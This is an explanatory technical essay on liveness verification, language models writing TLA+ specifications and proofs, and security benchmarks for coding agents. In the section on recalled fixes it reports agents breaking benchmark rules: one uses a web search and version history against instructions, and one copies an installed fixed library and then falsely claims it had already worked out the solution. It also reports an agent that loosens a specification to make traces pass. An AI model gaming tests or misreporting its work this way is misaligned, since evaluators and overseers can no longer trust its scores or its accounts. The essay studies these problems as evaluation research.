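Here $\forall j$ means "for every job j" and $\Rightarrow$ means "if … then". The formula means that for every job, at every moment, if the job is waiting, then it runs at that moment or later. The part after the colon can be shortened to $\mathit{waiting}(j) \leadsto \mathit{runs}(j)$, where $\leadsto$ means "leads to". If the formula used "submitted" instead of "waiting", and a job still counted as submitted after it had run, every job would have to run again and again.

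The symbols also combine. $\Box\Diamond P$ means that P holds again and again, and $\Diamond\Box P$ means that P holds from some point on. For an action $A$, weak and strong fairness are

$$\Diamond\Box\,\mathit{enabled}(A) \Rightarrow \Box\Diamond A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box\Diamond\,\mathit{enabled}(A) \Rightarrow \Box\Diamond A,$$

where $\mathit{enabled}(A)$ means that $A$ is possible.

TLA+, a language that Leslie Lamport designed for describing systems, uses this logic. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, give the general form of a TLA+ specification:

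$$\mathit{Spec} \equiv \mathit{Init} \land \Box[\mathit{Next}]_{\mathit{vars}} \land F$$

$\mathit{Init}$ describes the possible starting states and $\mathit{Next}$ the possible steps. The brackets mean that every step either follows $\mathit{Next}$ or leaves all the variables in $\mathit{vars}$ unchanged. $F$ contains the fairness assumptions. Without $F$, a system could satisfy the specification by doing nothing forever, so a waiting job might never run.

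### Two workers that retry in step

Suppose the service has an urgent queue and a normal one, each with its own lock. A worker needs both locks to move a job between the queues.

```python
def take_both(first, second):
    while True:
        first.acquire()
        if second.acquire(blocking=False):
            return
        first.release()
```

With `blocking=False`, the attempt fails at once if another thread holds the lock. Worker 1 calls `take_both(A, B)` and worker 2 calls `take_both(B, A)`. They can't deadlock here, because neither ever waits while it holds a lock. But they can do this:

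1. Worker 1 takes A.
2. Worker 2 takes B.
3. Worker 1 tries B and fails.
4. Worker 2 tries A and fails.
5. Worker 1 releases A.
6. Worker 2 releases B.

The system is now back in its starting state, so the same six steps can repeat forever. This is called a livelock: both workers stay busy, but neither gets anything done. CONCUR's starvation check would miss it because the check flags only threads that never run at all.

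Ordinary tests will almost certainly pass. If worker 1 tries B slightly before worker 2 takes it, worker 1 gets both locks and the pattern ends. Even if the workers stayed in step in half of all rounds, they would stay in step for 20 rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts. The pattern is more likely to last if something keeps them in step, such as a pause of exactly 10 milliseconds after each failure.

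### A counterexample that never ends

A model checker can find the endless run without waiting for it to occur. In a simple model of this code, each worker is in one of five positions: about to take its first lock, about to try the second, about to release after a failure, holding both, or finished. If releasing both locks counts as one step, the two workers can reach 18 of the 25 combined states. The checker stores these states and the steps between them as a graph.

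An endless run through 18 states must revisit some of them. If there is an endless run in which no worker ever gets both locks, there is also one that follows a path into a cycle and then repeats the cycle forever. So the checker searches for a cycle in which no worker gets both locks.

The cycle also has to be fair to count as a counterexample. The graph contains a shorter cycle in which worker 2 repeatedly takes B, tries A, fails and releases B, while worker 1 holds A and never takes another step. Worker 1 could take a step at any time, so weak fairness for each worker rules this cycle out. In the six-step cycle, each worker takes three steps per round, so the checker reports it.

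Assuming strong fairness for the successful attempt would hide the problem. In every round, B is free after step 1 and worker 1 could take it, so this assumption would exclude the six-step cycle too, and the checker would report that the requirement holds. It is safer to change the code so that both workers take A first. B is then always free when a worker gets A, and weak fairness is enough.

A tool that checks only safety properties can also find the cycle. The developer extends the model so that it can copy its complete state into extra variables once, at any moment. After that, flags record whether a worker has got both locks and whether each worker has had its fair share of steps. The tool then checks that the model never returns to the copied state with the fairness flags set and the success flag unset. Any violation is a path into a fair cycle without progress. The drawback is that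 the tool now explores pairs of states, and a model with a million states may have up to a trillion pairs.

The method also requires a finite number of states. If each worker counted its failed attempts, no state would repeat, so there would be no cycle to find. The developer would have to leave the counter out of the model or prove the property another way, for example with a ranking function.

### Language models that write specifications

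Writing a specification of real code has traditionally taken experts months. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do it. It contains 11 systems, from a 213-line spinlock (a lock that waiting threads keep retrying) to ZooKeeper's 5,360-line leader election. In the basic setup, the language model receives the code and a list of actions to include and leave out. Grading then checks, in four stages, whether the specification parses, whether the model checker TLC can run it, whether it allows what the real system did in recorded runs, and whether it satisfies safety and liveness properties that the language model hasn't seen.

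Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all from mid-2025, did well on the spinlock. For Etcd, a distributed database that uses the Raft consensus protocol, only Claude Sonnet 4 got past the first stage in the basic setup, and its specification matched 7.69% of the code's actions. Specifications that reached the last stage violated 8.3% of the safety properties and 41.9% of the liveness properties.

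For the spinlock, nearly all the liveness violations came from wrong fairness assumptions:

| Cause | Violations, of 70 |
|---|---|
| Fairness too broad | 42 |
| Fairness too narrow | 20 |
| Fairness missing | 6 |
| Error in the logic | 2 |

Weak fairness for $\mathit{Next}$ as a whole, for example, is "too broad" because it requires only that some step happen whenever one can. In the retry example, it would allow the cycle in which worker 2 runs alone. For Etcd, errors in the logic blocked progress before fairness mattered.

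These are faults in the specifications, so a developer who relied on them would get false alarms about working code. The opposite mistake, assuming too much fairness, is more dangerous because the specification then satisfies liveness properties that the code lacks, and SysMoBench's last stage counts those properties as passed.

The properties are also easy to get wrong. One of the benchmark's example properties is that the system eventually reaches a state where all threads are idle. Written with $\Diamond$, this is already true if all threads start idle. Written with $\Box\Diamond$, it can fail even for a correct lock, because two threads can take turns so that at least one is always waiting for the lock or holding it.

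The benchmark's developers later tested newer language models and reported the results in an article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers. Syntax scores were close to perfect, but the averages were about 46% for matching recorded runs and 41% for properties (safety and liveness combined). Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on properties. Many specifications followed the textbook version of a protocol instead of the code. In ZooKeeper, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude Sonnet's specification kept both. However, *SysMoBench* (2026), a review with the same title as the benchmark, raises the concern that the matching score may penalise specifications that sensibly leave out detail.

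Agents that can run tools do much better. Specula, an agent from the same group, gets full scores for both matching and properties, according to SIGOPS.

### Agents that prove liveness

Unlike a bounded model check, a proof can cover any number of workers or machines. Liveness proofs, however, have long lagged behind safety proofs. *Proving liveness with TLA* (Leonard, 2026) returns to a 2018 specification of vchan, a protocol for communication between virtual machines. At the time, Leonard wrote a machine-checked proof that data arrives unaltered, but only outlined a proof that it eventually arrives. The TLA+ tools have since gained support for liveness proofs.

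Strelbytska and colleagues had agents write such proofs on a large scale. Their pipeline translates TLA+ specifications into the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One agent writes a proof, a second reviews it, and scripts reject tricks such as `assume(false)`, which makes any statement provable. A rule-based translator produced 5,160 usable tasks, and agents using Anthropic's Opus proved 3,094 of them. The pipeline can't reliably determine whether an unproved property is false or just too hard to prove. In a sample of 492 tasks, the average cost was about two dollars per proof.

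They then gave eleven language models 40 of the tasks, ten of each of four types. Each model had three attempts per task and could revise its proof after errors. The models solved liveness tasks in 58 of 110 cases (ten tasks for each of eleven models), compared with 73 to 76 for each of the other types. GPT-5.6-terra solved all ten safety tasks but only four liveness tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 tasks. A perfect score was easier to achieve than it would be on unselected properties because all 40 tasks had known proofs, and Opus had supplied those proofs.

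These proofs do not yet cover running code, and Strelbytska and colleagues leave the link to implementations for future work. Neither the rule-based translation nor the agents' own translations are formally guaranteed to match the TLA+ originals.

### IronFleet and Anvil

Two earlier projects proved liveness for running code. One of them, Microsoft's IronFleet, verified both a replicated system based on the Paxos consensus protocol and a key-value store spread over several machines. Its proofs rely on assumptions about the network, such as fairness, which means that a message is eventually delivered if the sender keeps resending it.

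Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil*, built on IronFleet's approach to verify controllers for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs on clusters of machines. A controller compares the cluster with a description of what users want and corrects any difference. The requirement is

$$\forall d:\ \Box\,\mathit{desire}(d) \leadsto \Box\,\mathit{match}(d).$$

If a description $d$ stays in force from some moment on, the cluster must eventually match it and keep matching it. The $\Box$ on the left is necessary because no controller can catch up with a description that keeps changing forever.

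In a typical bug, a controller has to create a network service, then a configuration, then the application. It crashes after creating the service, restarts, finds the service and assumes that the configuration exists too. The controller keeps running, but the cluster never gets its configuration.

The proofs assume weak fairness for the controller and its environment. They allow any number of crashes and failed requests, as long as these eventually stop, since a controller that crashed at every step could never finish. They also assume that Kubernetes' built-in controllers eventually stop interfering with an update.

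Sun and colleagues took about 2.5 person-months to write and verify each of three controllers, with 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof per line of code. The first liveness proof took about two months. The other two reused its strategy and took around two weeks. Adding a feature to one finished controller, including repairs to the proof, took less than a day on average.

The work exposed a liveness bug in the researchers' own ZooKeeper controller and led them to a similar one in a widely used controller. Extensive fault-injection testing had missed the second bug because triggering it required particular timing and a workload that the tests didn't cover. After verification, 854 crash tests found nothing, but 993 functional tests found one bug that stopped the ZooKeeper controller from making progress. The proof had relied on an unverified description of ZooKeeper's interface that left out what happens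 when ZooKeeper is misconfigured.

### Lessons from a formal proof in mathematics

In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its agents wrote. According to DAPLab (2026), whose members helped build the platform the agents used, the proof took 11 days and has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. It is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of proofs in Lean. Verifying Anvil's three controllers took about 24,000 lines of proof, so length alone should no longer be a serious obstacle to verifying systems of that size.

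Anthropic says the agents failed at first because they lost track of the project, and succeeded once they had a shared graph of theorem statements and could choose from it what to prove next. Liveness proofs split up in a similar way, into steps such as "if the controller sends a request, the server eventually handles it".

But the agents began with a settled statement to prove and a human proof to follow. For a new system, someone has to write the requirement and the assumptions about faults, schedulers and other programs, and revise them when the system changes. Making proofs faster to write could reduce the months that Anvil took, but it wouldn't have prevented the ZooKeeper bug, because the proof was correct but relied on a wrong assumption.

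### The gap between model and code

The main objection to model checking is that it checks a model rather than the running code. Anvil addresses this with a proof that every step of the Rust code matches a step of the model, but most projects have no such proof.

Comparing the model with recorded runs takes less effort. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024), the program logs its steps, and TLC checks whether the specification allows them in that order. The method gives no formal guarantee, but it has often revealed differences between programs and specifications. It checks only what happened in the recorded runs, so in one of the SIGOPS tests, a lock operation went unchecked because it never occurred. Recorded runs also can't test the fairness assumptions, since every finite run is compatible with them.

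An agent can also loosen a specification until it accepts every recorded run. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did this for the database Kudu by letting a server overwrite part of its log whenever a message arrived. The recorded run then matched, but the model checker showed that a late message could erase a committed entry under the loosened specification. Specula therefore uses both recorded runs and model checking to check specifications. When model checking finds a violation, agents try to reproduce it in the real code by inserting delays that force the same order of events.

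With Claude Opus 4.8, Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems and reproduced them all in code. Developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 reported so far. One bug, dating from 2021, makes GCC's threading library hang if an outside thread finishes a task just after all the other threads have started to wait for one another. A reproduced bug is real even if the specification is wrong elsewhere. But if the checker finds no violation, the reliability of that result depends on how well the specification matches the code.

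Deterministic simulation avoids the gap by running the real code. A simulator controls the clock, the network and the disks, and makes its random choices from a recorded starting number, so developers can replay any failure. The simulator for the database TigerBeetle used to inject random faults throughout a run, such as crashing or restarting a server, dropping a message or corrupting data on disk. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) explains that random faults are good for checking safety but miss some liveness faults. For example, if the cluster gets stuck while one server is down, a random restart may free it before anyone notices. To catch such a fault, a simulator has to leave the server down, stop injecting new faults and check whether the other servers recover before a deadline, so TigerBeetle added a separate liveness mode.

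Tests of this kind can find many practical liveness bugs, because a stuck system often ends up in a visibly wrong state. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) describes a tool that found 46 serious safety and liveness bugs in ten Kubernetes controllers by comparing how the cluster developed with and without injected disturbances. But a simulator that schedules threads at random would probably miss the livelock between the two retrying workers, because it would soon let one of them take both locks.

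## Security benchmarks with hidden exploit tests

A service that gets stuck usually attracts attention sooner or later, but a security flaw can sit in working code for years without disturbing any ordinary user. Suppose that an agent adds a function to the job queue that saves each finished document in its owner's folder:

```python
def save_result(folder, name, data):
    with open(os.path.join(folder, name), "wb") as f:
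        f.write(data)
```

A test that saves `report.pdf` in Alice's folder passes. But users choose the names of their documents, and `..` in a path means "one folder up". If Alice names her document `../bob/report.pdf`, the function writes it into Bob's folder.

A tester who knows this attack can expose the flaw in a single run by saving a document under that name and checking whether Bob's folder has changed. The ordinary tests missed the flaw because none of them used such a name or checked Bob's folder.

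Several benchmarks use attack tests like this one to measure how often coding agents write insecure code. They share most of their design:

1. Researchers pick a feature that is easy to get wrong and write a request that describes only what the feature should do.
2. The agent writes the code. It can usually build and run the project and write tests of its own.
3. A hidden functional suite then checks whether the feature works, and a hidden security suite tries known attacks.

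The main score counts only solutions that pass both suites, because a program that does nothing resists every attack.

Exploit tests run the code, so when working code fails them, execution could have revealed the flaw, but the agent lacked the right input and oracle. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) follows one such attempt in detail. The model Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives of YAML files, a text format for data. It compiled its code and tested it with 27 checks of its own, which grew to 33 after it found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The YAML library's default settings let an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program creates, which can give an attacker control of the server. None of the 33 checks tried such a file. Two other models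 used the library's safe mode and passed every test.

*SecureVibe* (2026) compares the work records of agents that wrote secure and insecure solutions to the same kind of task. The agents that wrote insecure solutions were less than half as likely to plan and test for the unstated security requirements.

### SusVibes

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the benchmark SusVibes from real security fixes in open-source Python projects. Vibe coding means describing what software should do and accepting an agent's code with little or no review. For each fix, they take the version just before it, in which the feature works but has the flaw, and have one agent delete the feature's code. A second agent writes a feature request from the deleted code without mentioning security. It sees only the flawed version, so it can't reveal the fix. A third agent then compares the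 fixed code with the request line by line. If the fixed code does something the request doesn't call for, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

The tests that the original developers added with the fix become the security suite, and the project's earlier tests become the functional suite. To be usable, a task must give these results:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
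|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original feature with the flaw | Pass | Fail |
| Feature after the fix | Pass | Pass |

About 20,000 records of security fixes yielded roughly 450 candidates with suitable code and tests. Of these, 200 passed the automatic checks and 186 remained after human review. These 186 tasks come from 100 projects and cover 79 types of weakness. A reference solution averages 175 lines. The figures here come from the version published at ICML 2026 and don't match those in the December 2025 preprint, which had 200 tasks and different scores.

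Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent programs. Each cell gives the percentage of solutions that worked, followed by the percentage that worked and were secure:

| Agent program | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0 / 11.8 | 37.1 / 12.9 | 21.5 / 5.4 | 18.3 / 6.5 |
| OpenHands | 53.2 / 11.8 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 19.9 / 8.1 |
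| Claude Code | 41.4 / 5.9 | 34.9 / 6.5 | 40.3 / 8.6 | 12.9 / 3.8 |

SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced 106 working solutions, of which 22 resisted the attacks. With Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-agent solved far fewer tasks but produced 24 secure solutions. Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks in SWE-agent as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 2.5 Pro's code was secure more often (30.4% against 21.4%, averaged over the agent programs).

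Many of the flaws are simple once pointed out. In one task, the agent had to restore the code that loads a user's login session from a cookie. The agent's code read the session's start time and maximum age but never used them to check whether the session had expired, so a thief who had copied the cookie months earlier could still use it. A test with one expired cookie is enough to catch this.

For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues chose only features where at least one developer had already made a serious mistake, so the original developers' code fails the security tests in every task. These numbers are therefore not evidence that agents write worse code than people, or that four out of five working features agents write in general have a security hole.

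### The effect of security hints

If the agent's only problem is the lack of an oracle, telling it to think about security should help. Zhao and colleagues' basic instructions already included a general reminder to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. They also tried two stronger hints with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet. In one, the agent first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list of all those in the benchmark, and the other named the actual weakness.

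| Instructions | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Instructions name the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The hints added five or six secure solutions, but the first hint also reduced the number of working solutions by 13. Some insecure solutions became secure, while some secure ones stopped working. The agent picked about seven weaknesses per task but often missed the relevant one, especially when its solution turned out insecure. Most of the working code remained vulnerable even when the weakness was named, so the model apparently couldn't turn a label such as "timing leak" or "injection" into a defence in the code at hand. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the changes were small and the agent made only one attempt per task.

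Newer models respond much better. Wu and colleagues appended one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities:

| Model | Working, with the change | Working and secure, with the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% (−1.5) | 46.2% (+21.5) |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% (+0.5) | 38.2% (+16.9) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% (+2.5) | 37.6% (+15.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.4% (−3.2) | 19.1% (+1.1) |

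Three of the four models wrote far more secure code and lost almost no functionality. The two experiments are compatible because Zhao and colleagues measured what stronger hints add to a general reminder, while Wu and colleagues measured the effect of the reminder itself. The models are also about a year apart. A one-sentence reminder is clearly worth adding for developers, though more than half of the solutions still failed.

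### A timing leak in a password check

One SusVibes task comes from Django, a widely used web framework. Django stores passwords as hashes, scrambled values that are deliberately slow to compute. When someone tries to log in with a username that doesn't exist, Django computes a hash anyway, so that the reply takes about as long as it would for a real user.

Django's `verify_password()` function used to return immediately for accounts with no usable password, such as those whose owners log in through another service. An attacker could therefore try a list of usernames and infer from a fast refusal that an account existed. Django (2024) announced the flaw as CVE-2024-39329 and fixed it in July 2024 by making the function hash a random string before refusing. When SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the function, its version also returned immediately for these accounts.

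The test that accompanies the repair in Manfre (2024), *Fixed CVE-2024-39329*, checks for a function call instead of measuring time. It replaces Django's hashing function with a stand-in, runs the password check, and asserts that the check called the stand-in exactly once with a particular argument. This proxy for the real requirement is fast and gives the same result on every machine, whereas a timing test might fail because the server was busy.

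But the proxy can be wrong in both directions. A solution that took the same time by calling a different hashing function would be safe but fail the test. One that made the expected call but also did a slow database lookup for one kind of account would pass and still leak information through its timing. Django's own code comment describes the fix only as a way to "reduce the timing difference".

### SecureVibeBench and BaxBench

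SusVibes starts from the version just before a fix, when the flaw may already be years old. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead give the agent the task a developer was working on when the flaw was introduced. They began with 4,993 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, each with a program that triggers it. For each one, they searched the project's history for the change that introduced the flaw and ran the trigger to confirm that it worked after the change but not before. Only 254 cases passed this check, and further filtering left 105 tasks from 41 projects, all involving memory-safety errors.

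A solution counts as working if it gives the same results as the original developer's change on the project's tests. To count as secure as well, it must resist the trigger program and cause no new warnings from a security scanner. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result. Of its 105 solutions, 49 worked, and 25 of those (23.8% of all tasks) were also secure. Chen and colleagues reviewed a sample of the scanner's warnings and found that about half were false alarms, so a few secure solutions from some agents were probably counted as insecure. The trigger program can also miss vulnerabilities because it was made for the original developer's code, and the same mistake in code with a different layout may take a different input to expose.

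In BaxBench (Vero et al., 2025), the model writes the whole server side of a web application from scratch, given a list of the requests the application must answer and a description of each. Exploits designed by security experts are then run against the working application. The 392 tasks span six programming languages but cover only 13 types of weakness. In the original tests, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

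In October 2026, Kadam ran BaxBench on thirteen current models with one attempt per task. The three closed models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, wrote working, secure applications for 56% to 59% of the tasks, and the leading open-weight models did so for 40% to 52%. These scores are much higher than those on the other benchmarks. This may be because a model writing an application from scratch can choose a safe design throughout, and because the security weaknesses BaxBench tests for are among the better-known ones, but nobody has tested how much either factor contributes.

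### Newer models on SusVibes and LSCBench

Kadam also ran SusVibes. Every leading model, closed or open-weight, had a pass rate 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. These models therefore wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

For SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the same difference was 45 points. Models with similar differences can still vary widely in how much of their working code is insecure, because the two scores can rise together. If the difference is 40 points, a model that solves 57% of the tasks leaves 70% of its working code insecure, while one that solves 90% leaves 44% insecure. Kadam finds that the secure score on SusVibes rises with general coding ability across the thirteen models, with a correlation of 0.97, though some of the models are so weak that including them would be almost enough to produce a high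 correlation.

The set-up also affects the scores, so results from different groups can't be combined into a trend. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, maintains a public ranking on the older set of 200 SusVibes tasks. When it retested SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, 7.8% of the solutions were working and secure, compared with Zhao and colleagues' 11.8% on 186 tasks. GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor currently leads Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with 84.9% working and 24.0% secure. That 61-point gap is far outside Kadam's range, even though GPT-5.5 is only months older than his models.

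LSCBench, by Wu and colleagues, is newer and covers seven programming languages. Its 450 tasks come from 150 real vulnerabilities, each in three sizes: fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. Five of the six models tested solved about 90% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best secure score, 25.1%, and the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. On 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six models wrote secure code, so a second model that reviews the first one's code could catch some of the flaws.

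Taking more steps didn't improve results. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest, and some models took twice as many and did worse. Surprisingly, most models wrote secure code somewhat more often when they rebuilt a large part of the project than when they filled in one function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function makes the agent more likely to reproduce the original flaw.

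Results varied most with the kind of weakness. The percentages are for all six models together, without the reminder:

| Weakness | An example in the job queue | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Writing past the end of an array | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | Saving a document as `../bob/report.pdf` | 24.3% |
| Injection | Running part of a document's name as a command | 23.9% |
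| Unsafe loading of objects | Letting an uploaded file choose which classes to create | 19.0% |
| Access control | Letting Bob open Alice's document | 18.3% |
| Input validation | Accepting a negative number of pages | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | Fetching a page from the company's internal network for an outsider | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Showing a stored password in an error message | 0.7% |

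The defences near the top are part of careful programming in general. For example, a good programmer checks the length of an array without thinking about attackers. The defences at the bottom depend on a policy that the request doesn't mention, such as which data a reply may contain. Only one of 144 attempts got the last kind right, and the reminder to write secure code barely helped with it.

### Recalled fixes and leaked copies

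As with SWE-bench Verified, a model may have seen a published fix in training, or it may find a copy during the test. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reviewed the runs behind Endor Labs' ranking and confirmed 182 cases of what he counts as cheating. In 137 cases, the model reproduced the published fix from memory. The signs were long comments copied word for word, or the catalogue number of a vulnerability that did not appear in the task. In most of the other cases, the model used the project's version history or a web search, both of which the instructions prohibited.

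In six cases, the agent's workspace contained a fixed copy of the code. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 was working on Mako, a Python library. It found a fixed version installed in a folder used for testing, printed the source code, and copied the relevant function character for character. It then wrote that the installed version confirmed a solution it had already worked out, although the record of its work contains no earlier draft.

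Compagna also found scoring errors. The original script compared the number of failed tests with an allowance for tests that were known to fail. One solution stayed within the allowance and counted as secure even though it failed the security test. Correcting both problems lowered the secure score of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5% and raised that of GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex by 4.5 points.

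Endor Labs has a commercial interest in low security scores, but Compagna gives specific examples that others can check. Whether recalling a known fix should count as cheating depends on the purpose. A developer who asks for a password check benefits if the model recalls Django's fix, but a benchmark score should predict how the agent will do on new code, which has no fix to recall.

Memorization can also lower a score. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's published code, including the vulnerability. The flawed version has often been public for longer, and in more copies, than the fix. Because contamination can raise or lower scores, it makes them less informative. A team that wants to know how an agent handles the team's own code should therefore write a few attack tests for that code.

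Removing leaks takes considerable effort. Zhao and colleagues delete the version history. Wu and colleagues also remove compiled files, installed copies and revealing comments, and cut off network access, but these steps do not remove anything a model has memorized.

### What a security test accepts and rejects

A test written for one fix may reject another fix that is just as good. Five software engineers reviewed the security tests of the 200 SusVibes tasks that had passed the automatic checks. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original developer's code, and that another 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual but sound solutions. The reviewers rewrote tests with either problem where they could, and dropping the tasks they couldn't fix left 186. Scores on the older set of 200, including those in Endor Labs' ranking, may therefore be somewhat too low.

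Tests can also be too easy to pass. Some of the tests that Wu and colleagues took from an earlier collection searched the source code for certain text, so a solution could pass by including that text in a comment. The team replaced these tests with ones that attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required this version to fail.

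Even a well-made attack test covers very little. A SusVibes task has 3.5 security tests on average, all aimed at the one flaw that the project once had. In the `save_result` example, a developer could pass the test by rejecting any name that contains `..`. But if Alice names her document `/srv/bob/report.pdf`, Python's `os.path.join` discards her own folder and uses that path instead. The document is saved in Bob's folder again, and the test still passes. Undiscovered flaws can therefore only make the true rate of secure solutions lower than the measured rate. The measured rate also doesn't show how often such flaws reach deployed applications.

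An agent that could see the attack tests would probably do much better on them. *SecureVibe* trains a model with the results of functional and security tests, and the model's secure score rose by 10.9 points on SusVibes and 4.8 on BaxBench, neither of which was used in training. The model also improved on types of weakness absent from the training data, which suggests that it learned more than a list of attacks.

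### Flaws that single runs can't show

A test can't catch some flaws by running one input and checking the result, even if the input is well chosen. For example, a job queue might reply "no such job" for an unused number and "access denied" for another user's job. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but the difference between them lets a user find out which numbers are in use. Secrecy of this kind is a hyperproperty, so a tester has to compare runs and decide what to compare. The secret might show up in a reply's wording, length or timing, or in the order of a list.

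Time is the hardest of these to test because it varies anyway. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two averages when single measurements vary by a standard deviation $\sigma$, a tester needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

measurements of each kind, for an 80% chance of a result at the usual 5% level of significance. If a password hash takes 200 milliseconds and the noise is 20 milliseconds, a few logins are enough to reveal Django's flaw. For a leak of one microsecond under one millisecond of noise, the formula gives 16 million. A clean result also covers only the two kinds of input that the tester compared, on that machine.

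Weak randomness can't be detected from a single output. If a service generates password-reset codes with Python's `random` module, each code looks fine, and a large collection of them passes common statistical tests. But anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs of that generator can calculate all the later ones. A tester can write an attack for this weakness, but it will miss a different generator with a different weakness. It's much easier to read the code and see which module it uses.

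Even unlimited runs wouldn't settle access rules that nobody wrote down, such as whether a manager may open her team's documents or whether support staff may see the names of a customer's files. The hidden tests in these benchmarks can check such rules only because a project's developers had already decided them, usually after something had gone wrong. For a new service, the agent would have to ask the user. Wu and colleagues disabled the tools that agents use to ask questions, so their models had to guess.

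## Measuring time and memory in the worst case

A user can also harm a service without reading or changing anyone else's data. Suppose the job queue checks each document's title against a regular expression, which is a pattern for text, and an agent has written this one:

```python
re.match(r"^(a+)+$", title)
```

The pattern accepts titles made up only of the letter a. (Patterns with this flaw in real code are longer but fail in the same way.) `a+` means one or more a's, the outer `+` allows several such groups in a row, and `$` marks the end of the title. Python's matcher works by backtracking. It tries one way of dividing the letters into groups, and if that fails, it goes back and tries another.

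A title of ten a's matches at the first attempt. A title of n a's followed by a b can't match, but the matcher finds this out only after trying every division. Let $T(n)$ be the number of times it checks for the end of the title when n a's remain. The next group can take any number $k$ of them. For each choice, the matcher first tries to divide the other $n-k$ letters, and then checks for the end:

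$$T(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(T(n-k) + 1\bigr), \qquad T(0) = 0.$$

The sum for $n$ has the same terms as the sum for $n-1$, plus one new term, $T(n-1)+1$. So $T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1$, which gives $T(n) = 2^n - 1$.

| Letters a before the b | Checks | Time at 100 million checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 microseconds |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 11 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 3 hours |
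| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 130 days |

A test with a ten-letter title passes immediately, but four users who submit 50-letter titles can block all four workers. A proof of termination wouldn't have helped, because the matcher does halt on every title. A limit of 100 letters per title wouldn't have helped either, because a 50-letter title is enough to block a worker.

A developer who wants "efficient" code may have any of three claims in mind, and a sandbox measurement means something different for each:

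- This run was fast. The sandbox measures this directly, apart from noise in the timing.
- No input of size n takes more than f(n) steps. A slow run can refute such a bound if it states its constants, but there are about 141 trillion ten-letter titles in lower-case letters alone, too many to confirm it by testing.
- Memory doesn't grow without limit while the service runs. No finite run settles this, because growing memory may level off later and steady memory may start to grow.

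### Searching for slow inputs

The simplest way to look for slow inputs is to make them larger. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The plain solution tries every triple. A faster one goes through the pairs and looks up the third number in a set. The longest list in the benchmark's tests has six numbers, which make only 20 triples, so both solutions finish almost instantly. With 1,000 numbers, there are 166 million triples but only about 500,000 pairs.

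A large input is often not enough to trigger the worst case. For example, a title of a million a's with no b matches at the first attempt. Simple versions of quicksort are slow on a reverse-sorted list but fast on a shuffled list of the same length.

SlowFuzz, a tool from 2017, searches for slow inputs of any kind. It changes existing inputs at random, counts the instructions the program executes on each, and builds the next round from those with the highest counts. An ordinary fuzzer keeps an input if it reaches new code, so it does not prefer `aaaab` to `aaab`, which run the same lines. SlowFuzz prefers `aaaab` because it takes 15 checks, while `aaab` takes 7. Repeating this step leads towards the titles that block a worker. The search can get stuck when every small change makes the program run faster but a very different input would make it much slower. PerfFuzz, from 2018, reduces this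 risk by also keeping, for each branch in the program, the input that runs that branch most often, even if its total count is lower.

A language model can guide the search better. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WEDGE, a tool that combines a language model with a fuzzer. In one example, a contest program receives three numbers a, b and c and must decide whether $ax + by = c$ has a solution in non-negative integers x and y. The program tries values of x and y up to 10,000 each, which makes 100 million pairs.

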